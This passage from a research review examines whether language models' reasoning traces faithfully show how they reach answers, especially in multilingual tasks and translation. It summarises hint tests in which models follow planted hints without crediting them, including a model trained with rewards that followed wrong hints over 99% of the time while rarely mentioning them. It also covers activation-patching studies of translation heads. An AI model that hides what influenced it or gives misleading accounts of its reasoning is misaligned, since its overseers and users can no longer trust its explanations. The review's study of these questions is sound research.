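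The direction of the effect has reasonable support, but its size depends heavily on a few unreliable cells. Even if the effect is real, it is no reason to trust the Yoruba answers, because these models relied most on their reasoning in Yoruba, where they were usually wrong.

### Wrong numbers in eleven languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested reasoning models on school mathematics in 11 languages. They changed a number in the last sentence of the model's reasoning trace and counted how often its answer matched the altered number. The R1 models in the table are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

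| Answers that matched the wrong number | English | German | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 62% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 55% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 38% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

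Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. That is clearly true of R1-Qwen-32B, but the small models show no such pattern, and R1-Llama-70B followed the error least often in Chinese. The 32B model's reliance also doesn't track resource level, since it followed the error slightly more often in German than in Telugu. This doesn't count against the Reliance Hypothesis, which predicts no trend on mathematics.

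The Qwen3 models followed the wrong number at most 10% of the time, except for Qwen3-32B in Telugu. The researchers suspect that the models had already seen the problems in training. But removing the last third of the trace cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy by at least 72% in every language, which is hard to explain if the model remembered the answers. Perhaps the last third usually contains the answer several times, so changing one copy leaves the others intact. Repetition may also explain why deleting one sentence from Qwen3-8B's translation traces had so little effect.

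Swapping traces between languages had a much larger effect. R1-Qwen-14B solved 38% of the Telugu problems with its own Telugu traces and 87% with traces it had written for the Chinese versions. Its accuracy on the Chinese problems fell to 40% when it was given the Telugu traces. For this model, the quality of the trace mattered far more than the language of the question.

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces at regular intervals and asked the model for an answer at each cut. Averaged over all the cuts, R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. They took this as a sign that Swahili answers need more of the trace. But even with its whole trace, the model got only about 45% right in Swahili in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, against more than 90% in English, so the low Swahili average doesn't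 show how late in the trace the answer appeared. On competition problems, the model rarely got the answer early in any language, even English.

### Other tests of faithfulness

A model's reliance on its reasoning trace is only one part of faithfulness. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Onyame and colleagues, who put misleading hints into prompts in several languages and found that the models' reasoning almost never mentioned them. This finding is compatible with the evidence that models rely on their traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* shows that, in question answering, a hint can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned in the trace.

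In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, many of them unsolvable. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem had a solution, then checked whether the model's written verdict agreed with the classifier.

For Qwen3-4B, the two agreed in 69% of cases in English and 73% in French and Greek. For Llama-3.1-8B, they agreed more often in English (54%) than in Greek (50%). The wording of the prompt affected agreement much more than the language did. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B that a problem might be unsolvable, agreement on the unsolvable English problems rose from 48% to 77%.

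### Thinking in the reader's language

Someone who reads Swahili but not English would want a trace in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues found that asking a model for one often fails. When they told Qwen3-14B to think in Swahili about general exam questions, it wrote 2% of its trace in Swahili and answered 48% of the questions correctly. When they started its thinking block with a Swahili sentence, it wrote 96% of the trace in Swahili but answered only 24% correctly.

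The inserted opening may account for some of that loss, since inserting one in English lowered accuracy from 77% to 71%. Still, a readable trace here came with much worse answers. A product could instead let the model think in whichever language works best and then write an explanation in the user's language, but this adds another text that may not match the original reasoning.

### Explaining Hindi in English

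In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied companies' likely preference for English explanations, whatever language their customers write in. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B texts machine-translated into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, whether a passage supported a claim, or whether a post was hate speech.

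For each text, the model gave a label, copied out the words that supported it, and wrote a short explanation either in the language of the text or in English. The copied words always stayed in the original language, so the researchers could run the same tests on them in both conditions:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the share of texts whose label changes when they mask the cited words. A high score means that the label needed those words.
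- **Sufficiency** is the share whose label stays the same when they mask everything except the cited words.
- **Span agreement** is the overlap between the cited words and the evidence that people had marked, from 0 to 1.

These are Qwen2.5-7B's results for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In each cell, the first figure is for explanations in the language of the text and the second for explanations in English.

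| Language of the text | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Arabic | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.500 → 0.538 |
| Bengali | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.375 → 0.507 |
| Chinese | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.597 → 0.516 |

Masking the words the model cited changed the label 72% of the time when it explained itself in Hindi and 46% of the time when it explained itself in English, even though it was about equally accurate in both conditions. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and 19 of the falls were statistically significant.

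Banerjee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which English explanations look better to people but reflect the model less. The evidence that they look better is weaker than the evidence that they reflect the model less. Span agreement rose with English explanations in 16 of the 24 combinations. The main exception was Chinese, where agreement fell in four of the six combinations. For hate speech, it rose in only half of them. In one Chinese example, the model cited the slur when explaining in Chinese but left it out when explaining in English.

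Span agreement is also only a stand-in for what people find convincing. Bilingual raters scored a sample of the explanations, and their scores correlated with agreement at 0.67, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for differences. The example chosen to illustrate the trade-off doesn't quite fit it. The Hindi text says that it was raining and a woman took an umbrella. With an English explanation, the model cites only the rain, and masking it no longer changes the label, but span agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.50 instead of rising.

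Comprehensiveness may have dropped because asking for English makes the label harder to change, whichever words the researchers mask, rather than because the choice of evidence changed. This would also raise sufficiency, as in the table. Masking the same number of random words in both conditions would help rule this out.

These measures also test the words the model cites, not the sentences it writes about them. An English note on a translation from Hindi may similarly cite Hindi words that had little effect on the translation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

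### The Urdu result

If the Reliance Hypothesis holds for translation, Urdu translations should depend on their traces more than Spanish ones. But when Bao and Carpuat deleted faulty sentences from Qwen3-8B's traces, this fixed only 1 of 399 Urdu errors. Faulty judging may explain the low count, but the average COMET score also barely changed.

The model itself is the most likely reason. Qwen3-8B hardly responded to this edit in any of the seven languages, so its result is weak evidence about Urdu in particular. The larger Qwen3 models ignored most wrong numbers in mathematics, and the older Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in the exam study whose $\Delta \log p$ on knowledge questions didn't rise as resource level fell.

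The evidence from Ministral-3-8B, which does respond to edits, is mixed. Deleting the faulty sentence resolved 41% of its errors in Urdu, compared with 61% in Spanish. But the edit raised its Urdu COMET score by 0.018, more than six times the gain in any other language.

The two experiments also measure different things. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a wrong Urdu word from 0.95 to 0.60. The $\Delta \log p$ is then 0.46, a clear sign of reliance. But Bao and Carpuat had the model always choose the most likely token, so it would still write the same word, and the error would count as unresolved.

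The studies also edited the reasoning in different ways. Resck and colleagues inserted a mistake, while Bao and Carpuat cast doubt on one or removed it. A model that knows little Urdu may readily follow a false statement in its reasoning, but removing that statement doesn't give it the right word. Limited knowledge could therefore make a model both easier to mislead and harder to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had lost its only source for a word should at least have written something different, and judging by its scores, Qwen3-8B mostly didn't.

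The tasks also differ. In the exam study, the question, the reasoning and the options are all in Yoruba. A model translating into Urdu starts from an English sentence, and the printed examples of its traces are in English apart from the translations they quote. Finding an Urdu word for "down" is much like recalling a fact, but the model can reason in English about what "it" refers to, whatever the target language.

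A better test would have several models, including Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate the same FLORES sentences into languages with very different resource levels. The researcher would choose a phrase $w$ that appears in both the trace and the translation, replace it with a wrong one everywhere in the trace, and leave the edited trace $r'$ in the thinking block. The measure would be the same as in the exam study, with $x$ for the prompt and source sentence, $r$ for the original trace and $y_{<w}$ for the translation up to that phrase:

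$$\Delta \log p = \log P(w \mid x, r, y_{<w}) - \log P(w \mid x, r', y_{<w})$$

Rewording an unrelated part of the trace would show how much the probability falls from editing alone, and translating without a trace would show which phrases the model can already produce. If the hypothesis holds for translation, the probability should fall most for phrases that the model can't produce without its trace, and low-resource languages should have more of these phrases. If Qwen3-8B's probabilities still hardly change in Urdu, the hypothesis is wrong about that model's translations.

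## What the reasoning leaves out

Even if a translation depends on every line of its reasoning trace, its wording may come from something the trace never mentions. Suppose a model normally translates "chick" as *polluelo*, but writes *pollito* when the client's file contains an old machine translation that uses that word. Both translations are acceptable. If the trace contains only a remark that *pollito* sounds natural, editing that remark may show that it affected the translation, but it won't show that the old translation influenced the choice.

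Researchers look for such omissions with a hint test. They add something to the prompt to sway the answer, so they know what a complete trace should mention. The published tests use quiz questions, logic puzzles and mathematics, and nobody seems to have run one on translation.

### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, neither of which was a reasoning model. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes two of the experiments. In one, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option (A). In the other, the prompt included a suggested answer. The hints swayed the models, which then wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the hints.

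The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (C)".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read those traces and count how many credit the hint.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes this as a formula. With $a_u$ for the answer without the hint, $a_h$ for the answer with it, and $h$ for the answer it suggests, the score is

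$$\frac{\text{cases where } a_u \neq h,\ a_h = h \text{ and the explanation credits the hint}}{\text{cases where } a_u \neq h \text{ and } a_h = h}$$

If a hint changes 50 out of 200 answers and the traces for 20 of those 50 cite it as a reason, the score is 40%. The other 150 answers don't count because the hint didn't affect them, so their traces don't need to mention it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude mentioned these 41% of the time and R1 19%.

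Traces that omitted the hints were substantially longer on average than traces that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Omissions were also more common on harder questions.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for following wrong hints. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. This is relevant to translation because Zebaze and colleagues' rewards also scored the output, not the truth of the trace.

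Anthropic acknowledges that the tests had limits. The scenarios were contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, and the models could have answered them without writing out their reasoning. A harder task might force a model to write down more of what it uses to reach an answer.

### One model, four scores

Other studies got much higher scores for DeepSeek-R1. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used the professor hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested R1 and 11 other open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Cornish and Rogers used a fake developer's note.

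| Study | Hint | R1 traces that acknowledged it after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Average over several kinds | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | Five kinds, more explicitly worded | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | A developer's note with the answer | 30 of 31 |

These may not all be the same model. Cornish and Rogers ran R1 on their own hardware and don't say whether it was the full model or one of the smaller ones DeepSeek released under the same name. Young notes that the version of R1 available online may have changed since the Anthropic study.

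Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers read the traces. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 traces and got overall scores of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Two of the methods differed more widely on the professor hint. One had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace showed the answer depending on the hint, and gave 53.9%. The other accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", sent only the rest to a panel of models, and gave 97.3%. Many traces evidently mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds.

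Scores for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. They also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a hint claiming they had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint claiming the answer came from unauthorized access. The earlier-conversation hint is the closest of these to an old machine translation in a client's file.

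Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to the hints. About 87.5% of traces contained such words, but only 28.6% of answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hints in their answers, but nobody had asked them to say what had influenced them, and an answer to a quiz question can reasonably be short. The gap is still a problem for users of translation products, who mostly see the answer.

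### Hints that agree with the model

Most hint tests count only answers that change when the hint is added. Cornish and Rogers looked at every answer to 445 puzzles about the order of things such as birds or golfers. Each puzzle came with a developer's note that gave (A) as the correct answer. R1 mentioned the note for 283 of the 299 puzzles where (A) was wrong (94.6%), but for only 2 of the 146 where it was right.

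Only 31 answers switched from correct to (A), so in most of the 283 cases R1 mentioned the note and kept its own answer. The 94.6% therefore does not measure how often R1 admitted harmful influence.

R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so it may have left the helpful notes out of its reasoning because it didn't need them. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to decide to ignore the notes, and that a faithful trace would include that decision. This standard seems too strict, since it would require a trace to list everything that made no difference.

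The evidence on double-checking is better. R1 wrote about rechecking its work or trying another arrangement in about 62% of traces without a hint, 45% of those with a correct hint, and 99.7% of those with a wrong one. So the correct hint did affect the trace, even though R1 almost never mentioned it.

Something similar could happen in translation without changing the final wording. If an old translation matches the model's first choice, the model may compare fewer alternatives. A reviser would then see a short trace with no sign of doubt and might conclude that the sentence was easy.

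### Newer models and harder hints

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) is more encouraging. The researchers tested 11 models with hints that needed decoding, for example by solving a modular arithmetic expression. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have decoded the hint without doing so. The researchers suspect that training has entrenched this habit but have no definite explanation.

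This result may not carry over to a glossary entry, which needs no decoding. Outsiders see at most a summary of the leading closed models' reasoning, and the summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

The hint may also have influenced the model before the trace begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity from before it wrote any reasoning. The classifiers' predictions of whether the model would use the hint were as accurate as those of another model that read the entire trace.

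### Contradictions without a hint

A planted hint is artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions in models' reasoning about ordinary questions. They asked 15 models pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

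Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, correctly reasoning that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200. In the printed example, the reason given is that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument might seem valid on its own, but the model can't have applied the same rule in both.

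Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning toward yes or no on that type of question. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met both conditions for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. These rates aren't comparable with the much higher ones from the hint tests, because a hint test counts omissions only among answers that a hint has already changed, while these are shares of all the pairs, most of which gave the models no trouble.

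The order of the places might also change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the only sign of unfaithfulness was that the model cited different facts for the two versions. But in 18% (the median across models), the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which a change in recall can't explain.

The researchers also found cases where a model reached the right answer to a hard mathematics problem through an illogical step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example, which failed, and then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its trace. The researchers conclude that traces are more useful for discounting bad answers than for confirming good ones.

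In translation, one could ask a model whether *pollito* is better than *polluelo* in a given sentence, and then ask the reverse. If it justified a yes both times, at least one justification would be suspect. But it could reasonably answer no both times, because the words may be equally good. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that unfaithfulness is harder to detect when several answers are defensible, as they usually are in translation.

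### Silence as incompleteness

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from hint tests. A network combines many influences in parallel, but a trace is a sequence of sentences, so it has to leave out some of those influences. A trace that omits the hint may be incomplete, but what it does contain could still reflect how the model reached its answer.

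They first reproduced the usual result, mostly with small non-reasoning models, and found that about 80% or more of the traces omitted the hint. They then tested these traces in two other ways. One test replaces the trace with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other, from Tutek and colleagues, erases the content of a reasoning step from the model's parameters.

The table shows some of their results for the professor hint. ARC-Easy and OpenbookQA are sets of science questions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

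| Model and questions | Answers switched by the hint | Traces silent about it | Answer changed without the trace | Answer changed after erasing a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, ARC-Easy | 1,427 | 1,181 | 531 of 1,181 | 239 of 711 |
| Gemma 3 4B, StrategyQA | 102 | 83 | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 161 | 158 | 61 of 158 | 54 of 83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, StrategyQA | 72 | 68 | 12 of 68 | 47 of 56 |
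| Qwen3-32B, OpenbookQA | 84 | 55 | 31 of 55 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B, StrategyQA | 143 | 110 | 13 of 110 | Not tested |

Many traces that left out the hint clearly did affect the answer. Qwen3-32B, the only reasoning model here, changed more than half of its OpenbookQA answers without its trace. But the second row supports the critics. Gemma's traces left out the hint 83 times, and neither test found that the answer depended on any of those traces. The erasure test is also lenient, because it counts a whole trace as faithful if a single step matters.

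Causal mediation analysis gave more support to Zaman and Srivastava. Traces that did not mention the hint still carried part of its effect, though most of the metadata hint's effect bypassed the trace.

### More samples

Zaman and Srivastava also reasoned that if a trace omits a hint only because it is compressed, the hint should turn up when the model writes several traces for the same question. Let $n$ be the number of samples that switch to the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that credit the hint. The chance that a random selection of $k$ samples includes at least one that credits it is

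$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. Suppose 10 samples switch and 2 of them credit the hint. With $k = 1$ the score is 0.2. With $k = 3$, there are 120 ways to choose three samples and 56 of them miss both, so the score is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53.

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B's score was close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More samples barely raised the score with the metadata hint, or with a hint that used black squares to mark the right answers in worked examples and the suggested answer in the real question. Qwen3-32B was among the exceptions, and its scores rose with both hints.

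The rise to 0.9 is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeated sampling is enough to produce it, whatever the reason Gemma usually left the professor out. On single attempts, Gemma credited the professor in 17% to 20% of cases. If each sample had an independent 17% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 16 samples would credit the professor is $1 - 0.83^{16}$, or 0.95.

Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are selecting lucky samples. They answer that luck would make the scores grow similarly for every hint, whereas the scores for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat. But growth from luck depends on the starting rate. Gemma credited the metadata hint in only 10 of 2,282 cases on ARC-Easy, so luck would also leave that score nearly flat, at about 7% with 16 samples.

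Their automatic judge was also unreliable. On 100 traces that people had labelled, it found only 31% of those that credited the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually credited it. The missed traces and false positives roughly cancelled out, so the overall rates are probably about right. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests on traces without any hint-related words, and the results held up.

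I think their main point holds even without faithful@k. A low score on a hint test doesn't show that the trace played no part in the answer, and *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests an innocent reason why a trace might not mention the hint. The sentences in a trace help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint may not help with that.

But a trace can cause the answer and still mislead the reader. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that has to stay clear, which leads to the hinted answer. That interpretation may well have caused the answer, but the trace leaves out that the model adopted it after seeing the hint, which a reader would want to know. Users also normally get one trace rather than sixteen.

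### A proposed test for translation

Bao and Carpuat came closest to testing this in translation, but they edited traces and didn't plant anything in the prompt. The proposed design below uses four cues that a translator might put in a prompt, and its numbers are invented.

| Planted cue | Example | A reason the model might give instead |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested rendering | "I'd use *pollito*, but see what you think" | It is the more natural word |
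| Glossary entry | chick = *pollito* | It is the standard term |
| Earlier machine translation | A Spanish version with *pollito* | It captures the meaning best |
| Client's taste | "The client likes warm, simple language" | It suits the register |

Wording varies between runs, so comparing one translation with the cue to one without it would prove little. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of hints in quiz questions, drew 200 to 500 samples per question under each main condition. For translation, a researcher might take 100 samples with the cue and 100 without it, and count every form of the word, including the plural *pollitos*. A third set could use prompts with a glossary entry for an unrelated word, to measure how much a longer prompt alone changes the wording.

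Suppose *pollito* appears in 10 of 100 translations without the cue and 70 of 100 with it. Then the cue accounts for at least 60 of the 70. If only 20 traces list the cue as a reason, then it changed at least 40 translations without being listed in their traces. This holds regardless of which translations would have contained *pollito* anyway.

The cues should include both good and bad words. *CRoS* uses only hints toward wrong answers, on questions that the model otherwise gets right, so a changed answer is easier to attribute to the hint. In translation, the researcher would pick a wrong word that the model rarely writes by itself, so *plumilla* wouldn't work for Qwen3-8B. But R1 mentioned wrong hints far more often than right ones, so a test with only wrong words could make traces look more complete than they are when the model is given an ordinary, sensible glossary.

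Some cues will probably work better than others. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when an apparently reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models more often sided with the source. A glossary might therefore have more influence than a client's remark. An earlier translation may be a weaker cue, since the models that Marmonier and colleagues tested rewrote 87% to 99% of the human drafts they received. However, a model could easily keep the word *pollito* while changing the rest of the sentence.

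To take account of Zaman and Srivastava's objection, the researcher should sort the silent traces into two groups. Some will just state that "chick" becomes *pollito*, which is incomplete but not misleading. Others will give a reason other than the cue, such as register. The researcher can compare these with the traces written without the cue. If the model cites register to justify *polluelo* without the cue and *pollito* with it, the stated reason changes with the cue. The model may still have used that reason to reach its answer, but the reason doesn't explain why it chose one word over the other.

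If *pollito* came from the client's glossary but the trace attributes the choice to register, a reviser who trusts that reason may feel free to change it back to *polluelo*. The translation would then break the client's terminology.

An earlier machine translation is more dangerous, because its errors can look confirmed. Suppose it contains *plumilla*, and a model copies the word with a note that the diminutive suits a small bird. The reviser now has two translations that agree and an argument for the word, but all of this comes from one mistake. Revisers also tend to keep the wording of the draft they are given. *StalePO* (2026) compared 24,220 human revisions of English–Hindi machine translations with the original drafts and with a newer model's translations. The revisions were closer to the old draft in 55.3% of cases and to the newer translation in 23.7%.

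## What happens inside the network when a model translates

Deleting a line about *plumilla* from a trace, or adding a glossary entry to a prompt, changes the text that a model reads. With an open-weight model, researchers can also keep the text the same and change the network's calculations, by copying numbers from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. The two main studies of this kind on translation used models that translate straight away, without a trace. Similar work on Claude mostly covers opposites, poems and sums.

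### Heads, layers and patching

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP. The attention heads move information between tokens, so the list for the last token of the prompt can include information from the word "chick". Each head has learned which tokens to copy from and what to copy. The MLP processes each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the list, and after the last layer the network converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the numbers a component produces its *activations*.

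Activation patching tests whether the output depends on a particular component. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the word-level version with the clean prompt "Green → Vert, Red → Rouge, Yellow →", which should lead to *Jaune*. A corrupted prompt might be "Green → Verde, Red → Rot, Yellow →", where the examples no longer point to French. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt but replaces one attention head's activations with their average over clean prompts. If *Jaune* becomes more likely, the head carries information that the corruption removed.

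Let $p_{\text{corrupted}}$ be the probability of the right answer after the corrupted prompt, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ its probability after the same prompt once component $l$ has its average clean activations. The effect of the component is

$$\Delta_l = \log \frac{p_{\text{patched}}}{p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, if *Jaune* has a probability of 0.05 after the corrupted prompt and 0.40 after the researcher patches the head, $\Delta_l$ is log 8, or about 2.1. If patching the head doesn't change the probability, $\Delta_l$ is zero.

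Patching can only find components that carry whatever differs between the two prompts. In this example both prompts contain "Yellow", so a head with a high score probably carries the information that the answer should be in French. The test doesn't show how the network gets from "Yellow" to the right colour.

### One set of heads for the language, another for the meaning

Lasnier and colleagues extended the method to whole sentences. Patching measures the effect on one token, but a sentence has many, so they fed the model the correct translation token by token, compared its predictions after the clean and corrupted prompts, and patched where the predictions differed most. Patching at the first token identified much the same heads.

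Their clean prompts contained five example translations and no instruction. They corrupted these prompts in two ways. In one version, the examples were correct translations into a mixture of other languages, so the prompt no longer showed which language to write in. In the other, the examples were in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences, so the prompt no longer showed that the task was to translate. The researchers call the heads that repair the first corruption language heads, and those that repair the second translation heads.

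The experiments covered 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, with languages as different as Spanish, Japanese and Wolof. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten attention heads stood out, around 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in every direction.

The two sets were also largely separate. When the researchers took the top 5% of heads of each kind, the heads in both sets made up 13% of the heads in either set, or a little under a quarter of each. Two sets picked at random would share only about a twentieth of their heads, so the separation is incomplete.

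The researchers then tried to make a model translate without asking it to. They averaged the activations of the selected heads over many example prompts, then added these averages while the model continued a prompt containing only "Q:", a source sentence and "A:". Adding the averages for about 1% of the heads of each kind produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction. Using only one kind gave poor results.

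Switching the heads off had the opposite effect, and the damage depended on the direction:

| Heads switched off | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses; the model mixes several languages in one sentence | Quality falls more slowly; the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality falls more slowly; the model often repeats the source or translates badly | Quality collapses; the output stays in English |

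Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did much less harm. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the models' mostly English training. The models write English by default, so they need their language heads mainly to write other languages.

This is strong evidence, because adding the activations produces translation and removing them damages it. But it doesn't explain the choice between *plumón* and *plumilla*. The averages come from many unrelated sentences, and the researchers added the same ones to every test sentence, so they can't contain anything specific to a chick's feathers. They make the network write Spanish and keep to the meaning of the source, but another part of the network must still select the noun. The experiment best explains why the output is in Spanish, which translation traces rarely explain.

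The researchers also tried to interpret the averages by checking which tokens each one favoured. In a smaller Gemma model, the top language head gave "French" and "Quebec" for French, "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili, and "Brazilian" and "soccer" for Portuguese. The top translation head gave a jumble of tokens in different scripts, including "Pokémon" and "impactful". So a component can matter a great deal for preserving meaning even when a person can't interpret it this way.

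### The word "cloud" and the word "Nothing"

Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how models translate single words, mainly in Llama 2 7B (*Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, 2025). One prompt gives the English word "cloud" followed by 中文 ("Chinese"), and the model continues with the Chinese word for cloud. In the altered prompt, "Nothing" replaces 中文. The researchers ran the original prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from the altered prompt, and measured how the score of the correct word changed.

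They called a head crucial if this changed the score by more than 1%, and fewer than 5% of heads qualified. When the researchers disabled the crucial heads one after another, accuracy dropped sharply, whereas disabling random heads changed it by no more than about two percentage points. Some crucial heads attended mostly to the source word, others attended to markers such as 中文 and the colon, and a third group attended to neighbouring tokens. The MLPs took up information about the source word from around layer 15 of 32 and then moved steadily toward the target word.

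Lasnier and colleagues looked for Zhang's heads in the same model. They identified four of Zhang's top five as language heads, and the head Zhang had ranked eighth as the third most important translation head. But Zhang's top-ranked head had almost no effect in the newer test.

The difference in prompts probably explains much of this. Replacing 中文 with "Nothing" removes the name of the target language, so language heads should dominate the results. The disagreement about the top head is a reason not to treat any single head as the place where translation happens.

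Zhang and colleagues also kept only words that the model translated correctly. That makes sense for studying how translation works, but it would have excluded *plumilla*, and a study of correct translations can't show where errors come from.

The same method could address the question about traces more directly. A researcher could give Qwen3-8B the chick sentence with two versions of its trace, one with *plumón* throughout and one with *plumilla*. If the translations differ, some components must carry that difference from the trace to the output, and patching could find them. A second pair of prompts, with the same trace but different source phrases, would identify the heads that bring the word over from the source. Comparing the two effects would show how much the word choice depended on the trace and how much on the source. Neither head study attempts this, and both examined direct translation,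 so it isn't known whether the same heads matter when a trace already contains a draft.

### Two kinds of pivot

Translators who can't work directly between two languages sometimes go through a third, called a pivot. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models use English as a pivot, as a person might think in their native language. When Llama 2 translated the word for "book" from German or Russian into Chinese, the MLP outputs in layers 16 to 26 resembled the English word more than the word in any other language. The resemblance faded in the last layers.

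That is a hypothesis drawn from one word, and the evidence for it is only a similarity. Showing that the model needs the English-like stage would require disrupting that stage and finding that the Chinese word disappears.

Reasoning models can also use a pivot language in their written reasoning. In a position paper from Alibaba, Liu, Lyu and colleagues describe traces that go through English or Chinese although neither the prompt nor the language pair requires it. They call this "auto-pivot" translation.

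The written pivot and the internal one could each occur without the other, so the trace may not reveal the internal pivot. A model could write its whole trace in German while the activations in its middle layers still resemble English. It could also write an English draft and then translate mostly from the German source, which remains in the prompt. Replaying the trace with an altered English draft would test whether the translation depends on that draft, but testing for the internal pivot requires access to the activations.

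The two could also cause different mistakes. German *Daune* means only a down feather. If a trace glosses it as "down" and the model then works only from the gloss, the Spanish might come out as *abajo*, the direction. An internal pivot carries the same risk only if the middle layers represent something like the English word "down", with all its meanings. If they represent the idea of soft feathers, there is no ambiguity to pass on, even if that representation lies closer to English words than to Spanish ones.

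### Opposites in three languages

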